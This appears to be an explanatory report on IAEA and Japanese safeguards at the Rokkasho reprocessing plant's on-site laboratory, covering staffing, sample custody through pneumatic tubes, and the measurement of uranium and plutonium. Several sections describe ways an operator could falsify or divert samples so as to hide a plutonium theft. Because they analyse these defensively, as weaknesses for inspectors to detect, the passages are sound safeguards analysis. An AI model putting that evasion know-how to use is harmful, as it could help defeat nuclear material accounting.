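More than three-quarters had at least ten years' experience. The figures include time at other facilities. The 18 most experienced people must have started elsewhere, because the laboratory had been open for less than 18 years. NMCC revised the figures in its January 2023 corrections.

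The 45 technicians probably include people who maintain the equipment, monitor radiation or carry out inspections, as well as analysts. An undated English page by the Nuclear Material Control Center, from a time when the foundation had 160 staff, gives a total of only 40 chemical analysts for Tokai and Rokkasho.

NMCC's division of work had also become a problem. The analysis section at Rokkasho handled physical security, equipment maintenance and the laboratory's own nuclear accounts as well as analysis. In a paper for the Nuclear Regulation Authority, NMCC called these extra duties a heavy burden and acknowledged that it needed to improve its analytical technique and accuracy. In another document, which covers both Tokai and Rokkasho, NMCC told the regulator that the IAEA had asked for higher-quality analysis. NMCC responded by creating a separate section to look after the equipment and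 an office for safety quality control, so that the analysts could concentrate on measuring. The regulator approved the revised rules on 12 September 2022. The IAEA evidently has some influence over how NMCC runs the laboratory, even though it has no formal part in managing the licence.

NMCC had 174 staff in April 2026, the same number as in October 2024, although its annual budget had grown from 3.93 billion yen in fiscal 2024 to 4.10 billion yen in 2026. Of the 2026 budget, 3.48 billion yen is for inspections and analysis, 0.56 billion is for processing accounting reports, and the rest is for other work. The Nuclear Regulation Authority has budgeted 3.49 billion yen for carrying out safeguards in 2026, so nearly all of that money probably goes to NMCC. These totals cover the whole country and do not give the Rokkasho laboratory's costs separately.

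The NRA expects more work at Rokkasho as the plant approaches completion. In April 2026 it told operators that it had added four inspector posts in the 2025 fiscal year and three in 2026. NMCC's headcount has not grown in the same way. Its plan for 2026 instead calls for staff to review their experience from the plant's earlier tests with spent fuel.

The IAEA does not publish the number of analysts it assigns to the laboratory, but its job advertisement describes the role. The analyst is based in Tokyo, several hundred kilometres from the plant, and belongs to a team managed by the IAEA's laboratory division at Seibersdorf. The work includes separating uranium and plutonium, measuring them, checking the results and writing a weekly report. In the shielded cells, the analyst either prepares the samples or watches facility staff do it. Applicants need at least five years' relevant experience.

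The analyst's job involves more than 100 days of travel a year, and a later IAEA advertisement gives the same figure. The analyst spends some of those days at Rokkasho and others inspecting other nuclear sites. The arrangement resembles the weekly visits to La Hague.

IAEA professional staff normally serve for no more than seven years. An analyst who joined in time for the 2004 tests would usually have left by 2011, while many of NMCC's technicians have worked with nuclear material for decades. Regular turnover reduces the risk that close working relationships will make inspectors more lenient. But the people who remember how an instrument behaved ten years ago are more likely to work for NMCC, so the IAEA has to rely on its own records for that history.

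## Bringing a sample from the process to the laboratory unaltered

Before analysts measure a sample, inspectors need to know that it came from the declared tank and that nobody has altered it since. They call this continuity of knowledge, or custody. Custody was already difficult to maintain at Tokai, where inspectors could not see the tanks, and at Rokkasho the samples also travel between buildings through JNFL's pneumatic tubes. The IAEA therefore developed the Automatic Sampling Authentication System, which adds inspectors' equipment to JNFL's sampling network and tracks each inspector vial to the tank and back. Ehinger and Johnson described its parts in 2009.

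### From an empty vial to a full one

The two inspectorates choose which tanks to sample and give JNFL a sampling schedule. They also control the empty vials, which they supply in a feeding machine reserved for their use. JNFL gives the command to send each vial and controls its journey.

The polyethylene vial contains a vacuum and is closed by a septum, a thin seal that a needle can pierce. It travels in an outer cartridge through aluminium tubes at about 20 metres a second. Junctions with two, three or six branches steer the cartridge to a sampling bench, a remotely operated machine that can draw from up to 24 vessels. Each vessel has its own sampling head with a needle. The plant has 23 benches in six buildings, enough for at most 552 sampling points. The IAEA considers slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's vessels relevant to safeguards.

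The French company Cogema supplied Rokkasho's reprocessing technology, according to Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007), in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities*. Cogema also ran the plants at La Hague, where the sampling equipment is very similar. Flament, Goasmat and Poilane (2002), in *Computerized Analytical Data Management System and Automated Analytical Sample Transfer System*, explain how it works there:

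1. Liquid from the tank starts to circulate through a loop that passes the sampling unit.
2. A feeding machine sends an empty vial to the unit, where a rotating tool places it on the correct head.
3. The hollow needle pierces the vial, and the vacuum draws in the solution.
4. The unit washes the vial with water, dries it with air and removes it from the head.
5. A detector checks that the sample's gamma radiation is not too strong for the shielding at its destination, and the vial then flies to the laboratory.

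The vial holds about 10 ml and fills in less than ten minutes. The details may differ at Rokkasho, but the evacuated vial, the needle and the 24 heads are the same.

The circulating loop matters because liquid left standing in a pipe may date from an earlier batch. The vacuum also gives inspectors a modest check for tampering with the vial. If someone had pierced the vial beforehand, air would have leaked in and the vial should not fill properly. The check would miss an intruder who removed that air with a vacuum pump.

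### What the passage detectors record

JNFL has its own detectors along the tubes, which register a carrier when it interrupts a beam of light shining across the tube. JNFL uses them to check the route and to stop safely if a carrier jams. Inspectors could not rely on these readings alone, because a company that wanted to divert a sample could also falsify the readings.

The inspectorates therefore own and control a second set of detectors at selected points. These record the empty carrier's trip from the feeding machine to the bench, the filled carrier's trip from the bench to the On-Site Laboratory, and how long each trip takes. They also record whether a carrier goes to the inspectors' laboratory or to JNFL's, which matters because only a small share of the vials sent are the inspectors'.

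Here is an illustrative example of how a flight time reveals a detour. Suppose that a bench is 300 m from the laboratory by the normal route, and that someone sends the carrier on a detour of 100 m:

normal route: 300 m ÷ 20 m/s = 15 s

with the detour: 400 m ÷ 20 m/s = 20 s

The carrier arrives five seconds late. To hide the detour, the person would have to raise the carrier's average speed to about 27 metres a second. If the carrier also stopped long enough for someone to open it, the delay would be much longer.

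The smallest detour inspectors can detect depends on how much normal flight times vary. If flights on this route usually took between 14 and 16 seconds, an extra 20 m would add only one second and could pass as ordinary variation. This is a small weakness, because a detour is of little use without time to tamper with the vial.

The time at the bench is a bigger problem. If filling takes several minutes, as at La Hague, a few extra seconds there would go unnoticed, however precisely the detectors time the flights before and after. The bench is shielded and remotely operated, so reaching in by hand would be difficult, but JNFL owns and maintains it.

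### A diverted carrier

Someone who wanted to tamper with a sample might send it somewhere equipped to handle radioactive liquid, most obviously JNFL's own laboratory. The inspectors' detectors on that route should register the carrier, and its trip to the On-Site Laboratory would take longer than normal. If the carrier took a branch without a detector, the delay would be the only sign of the detour.

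Delays can also have innocent causes. At La Hague, the system can free a stuck carrier by pushing it back and forth. If this happened at Rokkasho, the sample would arrive late and the inspectors might not be able to tell a jam from a diversion. The safest response is to discard the sample and draw another, but by then the solution may have left the tank. An operator could exploit this by staging a jam whenever a sample was inconvenient. The inspectors monitor both their own sample traffic and the operator's, so they could notice if jams were frequent only on their samples, which would look suspicious.

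### A swapped vial

A cheat could also fill a vial in advance with solution that matches the operator's declaration and substitute it for the real sample. A light beam cannot detect this substitution, because any object of the right size that passes at the right moment produces the same signal.

The main protection is that inspectors supply the empty vial and receive it full in their own laboratory, so nobody needs to handle it in between. At La Hague, the feeding machines also mark each vial, and a computer checks its reference number. A number prevents mix-ups, but it protects against deliberate substitution only if it is hard to copy.

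Johnson and Ehinger write that the Rokkasho system assures the integrity of both empty and full vials, but they list vulnerability to tampering among the features of sampling systems that designers of future plants should reconsider. The most plausible place to swap a vial is the bench, where the carrier stops and the flight times cannot reveal a swap. Someone would have to install a hidden mechanism there or get a prepared vial into the machine during maintenance. If the inspectors' samples ever had to go to JNFL's laboratory instead, the inspectors would lose their protection at the receiving end. Kikuchi and colleagues name authenticating the samples as one of the difficulties of sending them there.

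### The wrong vessel

A vial's flight time identifies the bench it visited but not the needle that filled it. A full bench has 24 heads, so a vial can go to the correct bench, return on time and still contain liquid from the wrong tank.

Kazunori Fujimaki (2006) of JNFL writes in *Safeguards System of the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* that inspectors also use their monitoring of the tanks to check the sampling system. They have their own high-accuracy pressure instruments on the 12 most important vessels. For 80 others, they mostly take a copy of the signal from JNFL's instruments. The readings give the level and density of the liquid and show when it moves from one tank to another.

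Density is probably the most useful reading for this purpose, because the laboratory has a density meter. If the instruments in the declared tank showed 1.40 g/ml, for example, and the liquid in the vial measured 1.30 g/ml at the same temperature, then either the vial came from a different tank or the liquid changed along the way. The comparison cannot distinguish between tanks that contain very similar solutions, as neighbouring tanks in the same stage of the process may.

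Inspectors cannot use the fall in a tank's level to confirm that a sample left it, because the change is too small to measure. The best instruments at Rokkasho measured volume to within 0.05% during the plant's tests. In a tank holding 1,000 litres, that is half a litre, or 50 times the contents of a 10 ml vial.

### A rerouted pipe

Someone could also have altered the pipework behind the shielding so that the correct needle drew from the wrong tank. One of the authentication system's two stated purposes is to confirm that each sampling point is still connected to its declared bench.

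Inspectors cannot follow a pipe through a highly radioactive cell, so they depend heavily on what they saw before the plant started. The IAEA traced and documented the critical pipes. It could not check every feature relevant to safeguards, so it examined the most important ones completely and others at random. It also revisited randomly selected cells just before they were permanently closed. By October 2006, inspectors had carried out 58 rounds of design verification on the reprocessing plant, according to Fujimaki.

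A laser scanner developed by the Joint Research Centre recorded the positions of pipes and equipment in three dimensions so that inspectors could look for changes later. In 2009, it still needed modification before anyone could take it back into areas that had become contaminated. Ehinger and Johnson say that inspectors could in theory check the accessible critical pipes again, but only with great difficulty.

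While the plant is running, shielding keeps inspectors away from the sampling pipes, so they must look for indirect signs of alteration. If the density of samples from one sampling head stopped matching that of the liquid in the declared tank, inspectors would have reason to suspect the head's pipe. An alteration would be hardest to find if the operator made it after the last visual check and connected the pipe to a tank of nearly identical liquid. This would also be a major job, because the shielding blocks the operator's workers too.

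### An altered solution

An operator could change the liquid before it reaches the needle, without touching the vial. For example, someone who had stolen part of a tank's plutonium solution and replaced it with acid could connect the sampling loop to a small hidden container of the original solution. The vial would reach the laboratory unopened, and an accurate measurement would match the declared concentration even though the tank's contents had changed.

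Inspectors can again compare densities, because the acid would normally make the liquid in the tank less dense than the sample. But density depends on everything dissolved in the liquid, including uranium and acid, so a more careful operator could replace the missing plutonium solution with a uranium solution of the same density. When that solution moved on, the next tank would contain too little plutonium, and the operator would have to falsify the sample from that tank too. Each further falsification adds another hidden container or pipe that inspectors might discover.

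A sample can also be wrong by accident. Liquid from one part of a poorly mixed tank may not represent the whole. The operator has to stir the tank and flush the sampling line before drawing a sample, and the inspectors need to know that this was done. Johnson and Ehinger recommend that designers of future accounting tanks pay more attention to mixing and sampling. Undissolved particles, which caused trouble when the Karlsruhe operator filtered its samples, are less of a concern in Rokkasho's input tank because a centrifuge removes them first. Any plutonium in those particles then has to be recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

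### Evaporation

When water or acid evaporates from a sample, the plutonium stays behind and becomes more concentrated. The effect can be significant in such a small volume. If a 10 ml sample loses 0.05 ml, about one drop, its concentration rises by

10 ÷ 9.95 − 1 ≈ 0.5%

Even a loss of 0.01 ml to evaporation would raise a sample's plutonium concentration by 0.1%. The tank it came from would then appear to contain more plutonium than it does, which could hide a small theft. In a tank with 100 kg of plutonium, an error of 0.5% is equivalent to 500 g.

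The flight lasts only seconds, which leaves little time for evaporation. Delays before or after it pose a greater risk because the needle has left a hole in the septum. Evaporation also makes the sample denser, so analysts can compare its density with the reading from the tank, but the change may be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Johnson and Ehinger include evaporation among the problems that designers should re-examine. Passage detectors cannot prevent it, but a record of when the vial arrived can help inspectors decide how long a wait is too long.

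### A timetable that the operator knows

Because JNFL's network cannot sample many vessels at once, inspectors have trouble measuring the contents of a running plant at a particular moment.

At La Hague, the tubes carry one sample at a time, and filling a vial can take nearly ten minutes. If a single bench at Rokkasho worked at that pace, sampling ten vessels would take about 100 minutes. At full capacity, about 1.5 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in that time. Some of it could move from one tank to another between the first sample and the last, so inspectors might count it twice or miss it. They can use the tank monitoring to correct for known transfers, but the result then depends on more measurements.

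JNFL planned and simulated its stocktaking procedure extensively, but according to Ehinger and Johnson the preprogrammed system was still too inflexible for the IAEA's needs. Inspectors work around this by checking fewer tanks more often and by setting the stocktaking cut-off at a time when most of the material is in vessels they can verify.

Advance scheduling also weakens random sampling. Take an illustrative plant with ten tanks, in which the operator has falsified the declaration for one. Inspectors who choose three tanks at random have a 30% chance of including the false one. If the falsehood continues through three checks in a month, with a new random choice each time, the chance of finding it at least once is

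1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If the operator sees the list before declaring what is in the tanks, it can make sure that the contents of the three chosen tanks match its declaration, and the chance of detection falls to zero. Inspectors can guard against this by requiring the declaration before they reveal their choice. The operator may still have time to move solution into a chosen tank, but it would have to do so while the inspectors' instruments were recording levels and transfers. Shorter notice would make this harder, but the Rokkasho network is poorly suited to it.

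Durst and colleagues recommend more random inspections at short notice in future plants, with the operator declaring its main activities in advance. They also want instruments that can measure plutonium and uranium in the process to within 1%. Johnson and Ehinger also favour measuring inside the vessels. Such instruments could check many tanks at once, and inspectors would not need to transport a vial for every check. But instruments accurate to 1% would not replace the laboratory for the most important measurements, and someone would still have to calibrate them.

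A separate pneumatic network for inspectors would solve part of the problem, but these systems are too large for a duplicate to be realistic. La Hague's network has about 50 km of pipe and 127 devices for directing carriers to the right branch. A duplicate would also need its own benches and openings through the shielding. At Rokkasho, the inspectorates modified the operator's network instead, which left JNFL in charge of the benches, the junctions and the air that moves the carriers. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that an independent third party test every safeguards system for weaknesses, whether or not the inspectors share it with the operator. The advice applies especially well here because designers who failed to block a way around a tracking system may also overlook it when they test the system.

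### After the analysis

Unused solution and analysis residues still contain nuclear material. Staff can keep them in the laboratory's locked store or return them to the plant. The safety rules that NMCC filed with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2022 require the same written plan and approvals for a return as for a delivery.

If the material leaves the controlled area in a sealed transport container, staff check that the container is sound and measure contamination on its surface. The head of the analysis section then reports the outcome to the department head, the nuclear fuel supervisor and the director of the centre.

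The laboratory receives only small amounts of solution and plutonium. If it received 350 vials of 10 ml in a year, the total would be 3.5 litres. Even if every vial contained plutonium at an illustrative 200 g per litre, they would hold 0.7 kg of plutonium, less than a tenth of a significant quantity. Most samples would contain much less, because solutions early in the process are far more dilute.

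Once the leftover sample has mixed with other liquid in the process, nobody can test it again. If a result disagrees with the declaration, inspectors therefore need to keep the leftover sample until they have settled the difference. However, NMCC has to keep the total in the store below its licensed limit, so there is pressure to free space.

The records also have to last. NMCC's rules require it to keep alarm records for one year and records of radiation levels at the laboratory's shielding for five. These are safety records, but an alarm could help explain an odd result, for example if a glove box became too hot while a sample was inside. According to Fujimaki, the annual stocktaking at Rokkasho may take place up to 14 months after the previous one. By the time an inspector investigates a discrepancy, NMCC may therefore no longer be required to keep the alarm record for an early sample.

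Inspectors need the sampling schedule, the passage times, the tank readings and the analysis together to trace a result back to a tank. At La Hague, the operator's computer tracks each sample from the request to the recorded result. Inspectors at Rokkasho need their own record of this kind, because they would have to verify one kept only by JNFL.

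## Measuring uranium and plutonium: methods and quality checks

The On-Site Laboratory receives solutions with very different compositions. Dissolved spent fuel typically contains 150 to 250 g of uranium per litre and about a hundredth as much plutonium. Plutonium nitrate solution, from near the end of the process, contains far more plutonium but hardly any uranium or fission products.

Analysts have two main ways to measure uranium or plutonium. The hybrid K-edge densitometer shines X-rays through the liquid sample, produces a result in about an hour and leaves the sample intact. Isotope dilution mass spectrometry takes much longer because it requires chemistry as well as measurement, but it is considerably more accurate for the plutonium in spent fuel.

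### The hybrid K-edge densitometer

An X-ray tube sends a beam with a continuous range of energies through a cell of solution, and a detector on the far side counts the X-rays that get through at each energy. Absorption mostly changes smoothly with energy, but uranium's absorption jumps sharply at 115.6 keV (thousand electronvolts), where an X-ray has just enough energy to knock out one of the atom's innermost electrons. This jump is called the K-edge. Plutonium holds its innermost electrons more tightly, so its K-edge is at 121.8 keV.

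The size of the jump gives the concentration. Let T₁ be the fraction of X-rays that pass through the solution just below uranium's edge, and T₂ the fraction just above it:

T₁ = exp[−(μ₁c + m)d]

T₂ = exp[−(μ₂c + m)d]

Here c is the uranium concentration and d the thickness of the liquid. The coefficients μ₁ and μ₂ express how strongly uranium absorbs on either side of the edge, and m is the absorption by everything else in the solution. Since m hardly changes over such a small step in energy, dividing the first equation by the second removes it:

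T₁/T₂ = exp[(μ₂ − μ₁)cd]

c = ln(T₁/T₂) ÷ [(μ₂ − μ₁)d]

For uranium, μ₂ − μ₁ is about 3.5 cm²/g. Suppose that the cell is 2 cm thick and that 4.06 times as many X-rays get through just below the edge as just above it. Then

c = ln 4.06 ÷ (3.5 × 2) ≈ 0.200 g/cm³, or 200 g per litre

Analysts calibrate the instrument with solutions of known concentration instead of relying on published absorption figures. They count X-rays in two bands slightly away from the edge because the detector blurs the jump in absorption there. The sample's own radiation barely affects the measurement because the beam that emerges from the sample is about a thousand times stronger.

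The same formula works for plutonium nitrate at plutonium's absorption edge, but spent fuel solution contains too little plutonium to measure this way. At 2 g per litre, the jump at the edge would be only about 1.4%, and a 0.1% error in measuring the ratio T₁/T₂ would cause a 7% error in the plutonium result.

Analysts therefore use fluorescence. When the beam knocks out an inner electron, another electron drops into its place and the atom gives off an X-ray whose energy depends on the element. The strongest of these X-rays is near 98 keV for uranium and 104 keV for plutonium. A second detector counts both and, after calibration, the ratio of the counts gives the ratio of plutonium to uranium. If the uranium concentration is 200 g per litre and the ratio is 1 to 100, the plutonium concentration is 2 g per litre.

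Fission products complicate the fluorescence measurement because their gamma rays also make uranium and plutonium fluoresce. To correct for this, analysts count the sample's own emissions with the X-ray tube switched off and subtract them. The software also has to correct for an overlap between a plutonium line and a uranium line.

*Application of Hybrid K-Edge Densitometry in Reprocessing Facilities* (Venkataraman, Shah and Smith, 2024) describes three 1,000-second counts, 50 minutes in all, as common practice, and gives the precision as 0.3% or better for uranium and 1% for plutonium. The operator's own laboratory at La Hague uses the technique for about 16,000 analyses a year, mostly to control the process, where an uncertainty of up to 5% is acceptable, while inspectors need precision close to the best the instrument can achieve.

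Those limits depend little on the number of X-rays counted. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Determination of Uranium and Plutonium Concentration* (2018) breaks down the uncertainty of a uranium measurement as follows.

| Source of error | Uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|
| Counting, 3 × 1,000 seconds | 0.15 |
| Variation in thickness within a batch of cells | under 0.1 |
| Position of the cell | under 0.1 |
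| Other substances in the solution | under 0.2 |
| Temperature, per degree Celsius | 0.05 |
| Concentration of the calibration solutions | 0.2 |
| Departure from a straight-line response | under 0.2 |
| Variability of the instrument | under 0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the largest entries contribute the most. Counting long enough to eliminate the counting error would lower the total only from about 0.50% to 0.48%. Eliminating the instrument's variability would lower it to 0.41%. Several entries are upper limits, and a well-run instrument can achieve a lower total.

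Delaying a measurement adds an error that the table does not include. According to ASTM International, evaporation can make a solution left in its vial up to 0.2% more concentrated every hour. In plutonium-rich solutions, radiation also breaks up the liquid and forms bubbles, with unpredictable effects on the result. A vial of plutonium nitrate therefore needs to be measured promptly, even when the result is not urgent.

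For very dilute solutions, NMCC also lists an absorption spectrophotometer, which measures how much light the plutonium absorbs. It is much less precise, but a larger percentage error matters less because a dilute solution usually contains very little plutonium.

### Isotope dilution

In isotope dilution, the analyst adds a spike, which is a known amount of plutonium with an unusual mixture of isotopes, to a measured amount of sample. Once the two have mixed thoroughly, the analyst uses the isotope ratio of the blend to calculate how much plutonium the sample contained. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a pond in much the same way, by releasing 100 marked fish and seeing what share of a later catch is marked.

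For plutonium, the spike consists almost entirely of plutonium-239, and plutonium-240 can serve as the reference isotope. Let n be the amount of the reference isotope in the sample and s the amount in the spike. Let Rx, Rs and Rb be the ratios of the spike isotope to the reference isotope in the sample, the spike and the blend. The sample then contributes Rx·n of plutonium-239 and the spike contributes Rs·s, so the ratio in the blend is

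Rb = (Rx·n + Rs·s) ÷ (n + s)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in n gives

n(Rb − Rx) = s(Rs − Rb)

n = s(Rs − Rb) ÷ (Rb − Rx)

Take 1 ml of spent fuel solution whose plutonium has 2.5 atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-240. The spike has a ratio of 50 and contains 0.16 micromoles of plutonium-240, and the mass spectrometer gives a ratio of 6 for the blend. Then

n = 0.16 × (50 − 6) ÷ (6 − 2.5) ≈ 2.01 micromoles of plutonium-240

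The sample also contains 2.5 times as much plutonium-239, or 5.03 micromoles. The two isotopes together weigh about 1.68 mg, so the concentration is 1.68 g per litre before the analyst includes the less common isotopes in the total. The analyst measures uranium the same way, with uranium-235 as the spike isotope and uranium-238 as the reference.

The amount of spike has to suit the sample. In this example, an error of 0.1% in the blend ratio changes the answer by just under 0.2%. With a tenth as much spike, the blend's ratio would be about 2.87, close to the sample's 2.5, and the same error would change the answer by about 0.8%. The densitometer can provide a rough concentration beforehand, which helps in choosing the amount of spike.

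The method's main advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to recover all the plutonium. Once the spike and sample have mixed completely, half of the blend can be lost during the chemical work without changing the ratio. But the analyst must know the amounts of sample and spike accurately, because a 0.1% error in either causes a 0.1% error in the result.

Older spikes contained only micrograms of material, so analysts first had to dilute the spent fuel solution, which introduced another error. Large dried spikes contain milligrams, so analysts can add them directly to the undiluted sample. *Verification measurements of the IRMM-1027 and the IAEA large-sized dried (LSD) spikes* (Jakopič, Aregbe and colleagues, 2016) describes how the IAEA makes these spikes for the On-Site Laboratory. Staff dissolve certified uranium and plutonium metal, dispense the solution into small glass vials and dry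 it at 125–135°C to a glassy deposit. The three batches in the study had 340 to 360 vials each, with up to 2 mg of plutonium and 11 to 31 mg of uranium in each vial.

JNFL has used similar spikes from the Joint Research Centre's site at Geel in Belgium, which produces about 1,200 a year. With different suppliers, an error in one side's spikes would appear as a difference between the operator's results and the inspectors'. However, the suppliers are not wholly independent, because two of the three IAEA batches and all four from Geel started from the same type of French plutonium metal. If the certified value of that metal were wrong, both sides' results could shift together, and comparing them might not reveal the error.

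After adding the spike, analysts separate the uranium from the plutonium on a column of resin and dry a tiny amount of each onto a metal filament. The IAEA uses about 100 billionths of a gram of plutonium when it measures its spikes. In a thermal ionization mass spectrometer, heat evaporates the atoms and gives them an electric charge, a high voltage accelerates them, and a magnet bends their paths. The paths of lighter isotopes bend more, so the instrument can collect each isotope separately.

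Lighter isotopes evaporate slightly faster, so the measured ratio drifts as the sample heats up. Laboratories commonly deal with this by evaporating the whole sample and adding up the signals from start to finish.

The two methods also report results in different units. The densitometer gives grams per litre, whereas isotope dilution with a weighed sample gives grams of plutonium per gram of solution. Analysts need the solution's density to compare them. At 1.40 g/ml, for example, 2.00 g of plutonium per litre equals 1.43 mg per gram.

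### The target values

Inspectors need to know how much error to expect. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists uncertainties that a typical laboratory should achieve on a single sample under ordinary working conditions. These values are goals and have no regulatory force.

European safeguards laboratories drew up the first such list in 1979, and the IAEA issued its own in 1993. The 2000 edition was the On-Site Laboratory's first standard. A new edition replaced it in 2010, and the current one dates from September 2022. Experts who worked on the current edition proposed reviewing the list continuously instead of every ten years.

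| Method | Element | Random (%) | Systematic (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid densitometer, spent fuel solution | Uranium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Hybrid densitometer, spent fuel solution | Plutonium | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| K-edge alone, plutonium solution | Plutonium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Isotope dilution, shielded cell, undiluted sample | Either | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Isotope dilution, shielded cell, diluted sample | Either | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
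| Isotope dilution, glove box, undiluted sample | Either | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Isotope dilution, glove box, diluted sample | Either | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

Each figure is one standard deviation, and the total is the square root of the sum of the squared random and systematic errors. Random errors largely cancel over many batches, but systematic errors, which are consistent biases, do not. If inspectors measured the plutonium in 100 equal batches of spent fuel with the densitometer, the random error would shrink tenfold to 0.08%, but a systematic error that lasted all year would remain at 0.5%. On a year's 8 tonnes of plutonium, that systematic error would be 40 kg, or five significant quantities. With isotope dilution in a shielded cell, it would be 16 kg.

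The IAEA estimates most of these figures from its database of more than 30 years of measurements by operators and inspectors on the same material. Specialists from laboratories, plants and national authorities then review the estimates. The values are realistic because they include the effects of mistakes and disturbances that a laboratory's own error budget might omit. However, the method misses errors that operators and inspectors share, because these do not affect the differences between their measurements.

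### Why the laboratory keeps both methods

For uranium in spent fuel, the densitometer and isotope dilution in a shielded cell have the same target uncertainty, 0.28%, so the densitometer is the obvious choice for a routine check. For plutonium, however, the densitometer's uncertainty is more than three times that of isotope dilution.

The gain from the slower method is smaller for a whole tank than for a single vial. The IAEA's figures for drawing a sample of spent fuel solution combine to an uncertainty of 0.36%, partly because of evaporation, and measuring the volume of a modern accounting tank adds 0.12%. The uncertainty of the plutonium in the tank is therefore

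with the densitometer: √(0.94² + 0.36² + 0.12²) ≈ 1.01%

with isotope dilution: √(0.28² + 0.36² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.47%

For a tank containing 10 kg of plutonium, that is about 100 g compared with 47 g. Even perfect laboratory analysis could not bring it below 0.38%, so beyond a certain point the inspectors would gain more from improving the sampling than from improving the analysis.

Isotope dilution is also used to check the densitometer, whose X-ray results depend on calibration solutions with concentrations established by another method. Partly for this reason, the European on-site laboratories also measured about 10% of their samples by isotope dilution. The mass spectrometer provides the isotopic composition, which the densitometer does not. The two methods are vulnerable to different mistakes, so a bubble in the X-ray cell or a badly weighed spike is likely to make their results disagree.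 If the densitometer breaks down, isotope dilution can replace it.

Separating uranium from plutonium causes much of the delay in isotope dilution. The step is needed because a mass spectrometer sorts atoms by mass and cannot distinguish uranium-238 from plutonium-238. In a study published in 2013, the On-Site Laboratory and Seibersdorf tested whether they could skip it to get urgent results sooner. They prepared synthetic mixtures ranging from ten parts plutonium per part uranium to 100 parts uranium per part plutonium, and measured them on the same model of mass spectrometer at both laboratories.

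Uranium did not significantly interfere with measurements of the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which matters most at Rokkasho. Even with a hundredfold excess of uranium, the results differed from the certified ratio by no more than 0.01%. Measurements of the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 were less reliable because plutonium-238 could add to the uranium-238 signal.

Plutonium from heavily used fuel contains about 1% plutonium-238. A rough calculation, assuming that uranium and plutonium evaporate and gain a charge equally easily, gives a uranium-238 signal about 1% too high for an even mixture of the two, which is several times the target uncertainty. With 100 parts uranium to one part plutonium, the excess would be only 0.01%.

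Skipping the separation therefore makes sense when a plutonium result is needed urgently from the mixed solutions late in the process, but it is riskier for uranium in those solutions. The synthetic mixtures also represent purified products better than they represent dissolved spent fuel, which contains many fission products.

### Comparing the operator's value with the inspectors'

Suppose JNFL declares 2.000 g of plutonium per litre in a tank of spent fuel solution, based on isotope dilution with an uncertainty of 0.28%. The inspectors measure the same sample with the densitometer and get 1.970 g per litre, with an uncertainty of 0.94%. The difference is

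(2.000 − 1.970) ÷ 2.000 = 1.5%

Both measurements can be wrong, so the inspectors have to combine their uncertainties:

√(0.28² + 0.94²) ≈ 0.98%

The difference is about 1.5 times the combined uncertainty. If the inspectors investigate anything above three times, they would let this one pass. Now suppose they repeat the analysis by isotope dilution and again get 1.970. The combined uncertainty falls to

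√(0.28² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.40%

and the same difference of 1.5% is now about 3.8 times as large, which calls for an explanation. The first result did not show that the declaration was right, only that the densitometer was too imprecise to prove it wrong.

The result of the comparison also depends on whether the two sides measured the same vial. If each side drew its own sample, the random part of the sampling error, 0.3% per sample, counts twice. The combined uncertainty then rises to about 0.58%, and the difference is only 2.6 times that uncertainty, which is below the limit again. Inspectors could settle the question by taking more samples if the solution were still in the tank.

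The comparison is meaningful only if the two results are independent, so neither side's analysts should be able to adjust a figure after seeing the other's. NMCC tests operators' declared values against its own analyses in this way. It also checks that a plant's actual measurement errors stay within those stated in its design information. This check is important because an operator that exaggerated its measurement errors would widen the range of differences that inspectors accept.

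### Testing the laboratory itself

If the inspectors' result differs from the operator's, the inspectors' result may be wrong. A proficiency test is one way to find out how often the inspectors make such errors. In this test, an outside organiser sends laboratories a sample whose composition it knows but does not disclose.

The On-Site Laboratory has taken part in more such tests since 2008, both Japanese and international (Duhamel, Decaillon and colleagues, 2014, *Continuous Analytical Performances Monitoring at the On Site Laboratory*). Its staff scheduled the tests to cover most of the laboratory's methods. They also used analysis of variance, a statistical technique, to separate random, systematic and long-term systematic errors.

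In a made-up example, a laboratory takes three tests in different years and measures each sample twice. The figures are percentage differences from the true value.

| Test | First result | Second result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The two results in each test differ by 0.2 percentage points, which corresponds to a random error of about 0.14%. The test averages vary more than this error can explain. The remaining variation corresponds to a systematic error of about 0.28% that changes from test to test, perhaps with each new calibration. The average of all six results is +0.2%, which could be a lasting bias. But with only three tests, the uncertainty of that average is nearly as large as the average itself, so a laboratory needs years of tests to distinguish a lasting bias from chance.

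Analysts can reduce random error by repeating measurements. When an error changes between tests, they have to look at what else changed, such as the calibration or the batch of spikes. A lasting bias suggests a fault in the method or its reference material.

An international comparison run by the Joint Research Centre gives some idea of how well laboratories measure this kind of sample. *REIMEP-17* (Jakopič, Buják and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers dissolved mixed uranium and plutonium fuel and added natural uranium to imitate spent fuel solution. Each participant was to receive one sample at realistic strength and one diluted. The results were generally satisfactory and consistent with the 2010 target values, though they are evidence about the methods in general rather than about Rokkasho.

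The organisers scored each result in two ways. A z-score divides a laboratory's error by a fixed target uncertainty, and a zeta-score divides it by the combined uncertainty that the laboratory and the organisers claim. A laboratory that is wrong by 0.2% when the target is 0.28% has a z-score of 0.7, which is good. If it claims an uncertainty of only 0.05% and the reference value has an uncertainty of 0.03%, its zeta-score is 3.4, which is bad. This laboratory measures well enough but understates its uncertainty, and an inspector who relied on the stated figure would raise false alarms.

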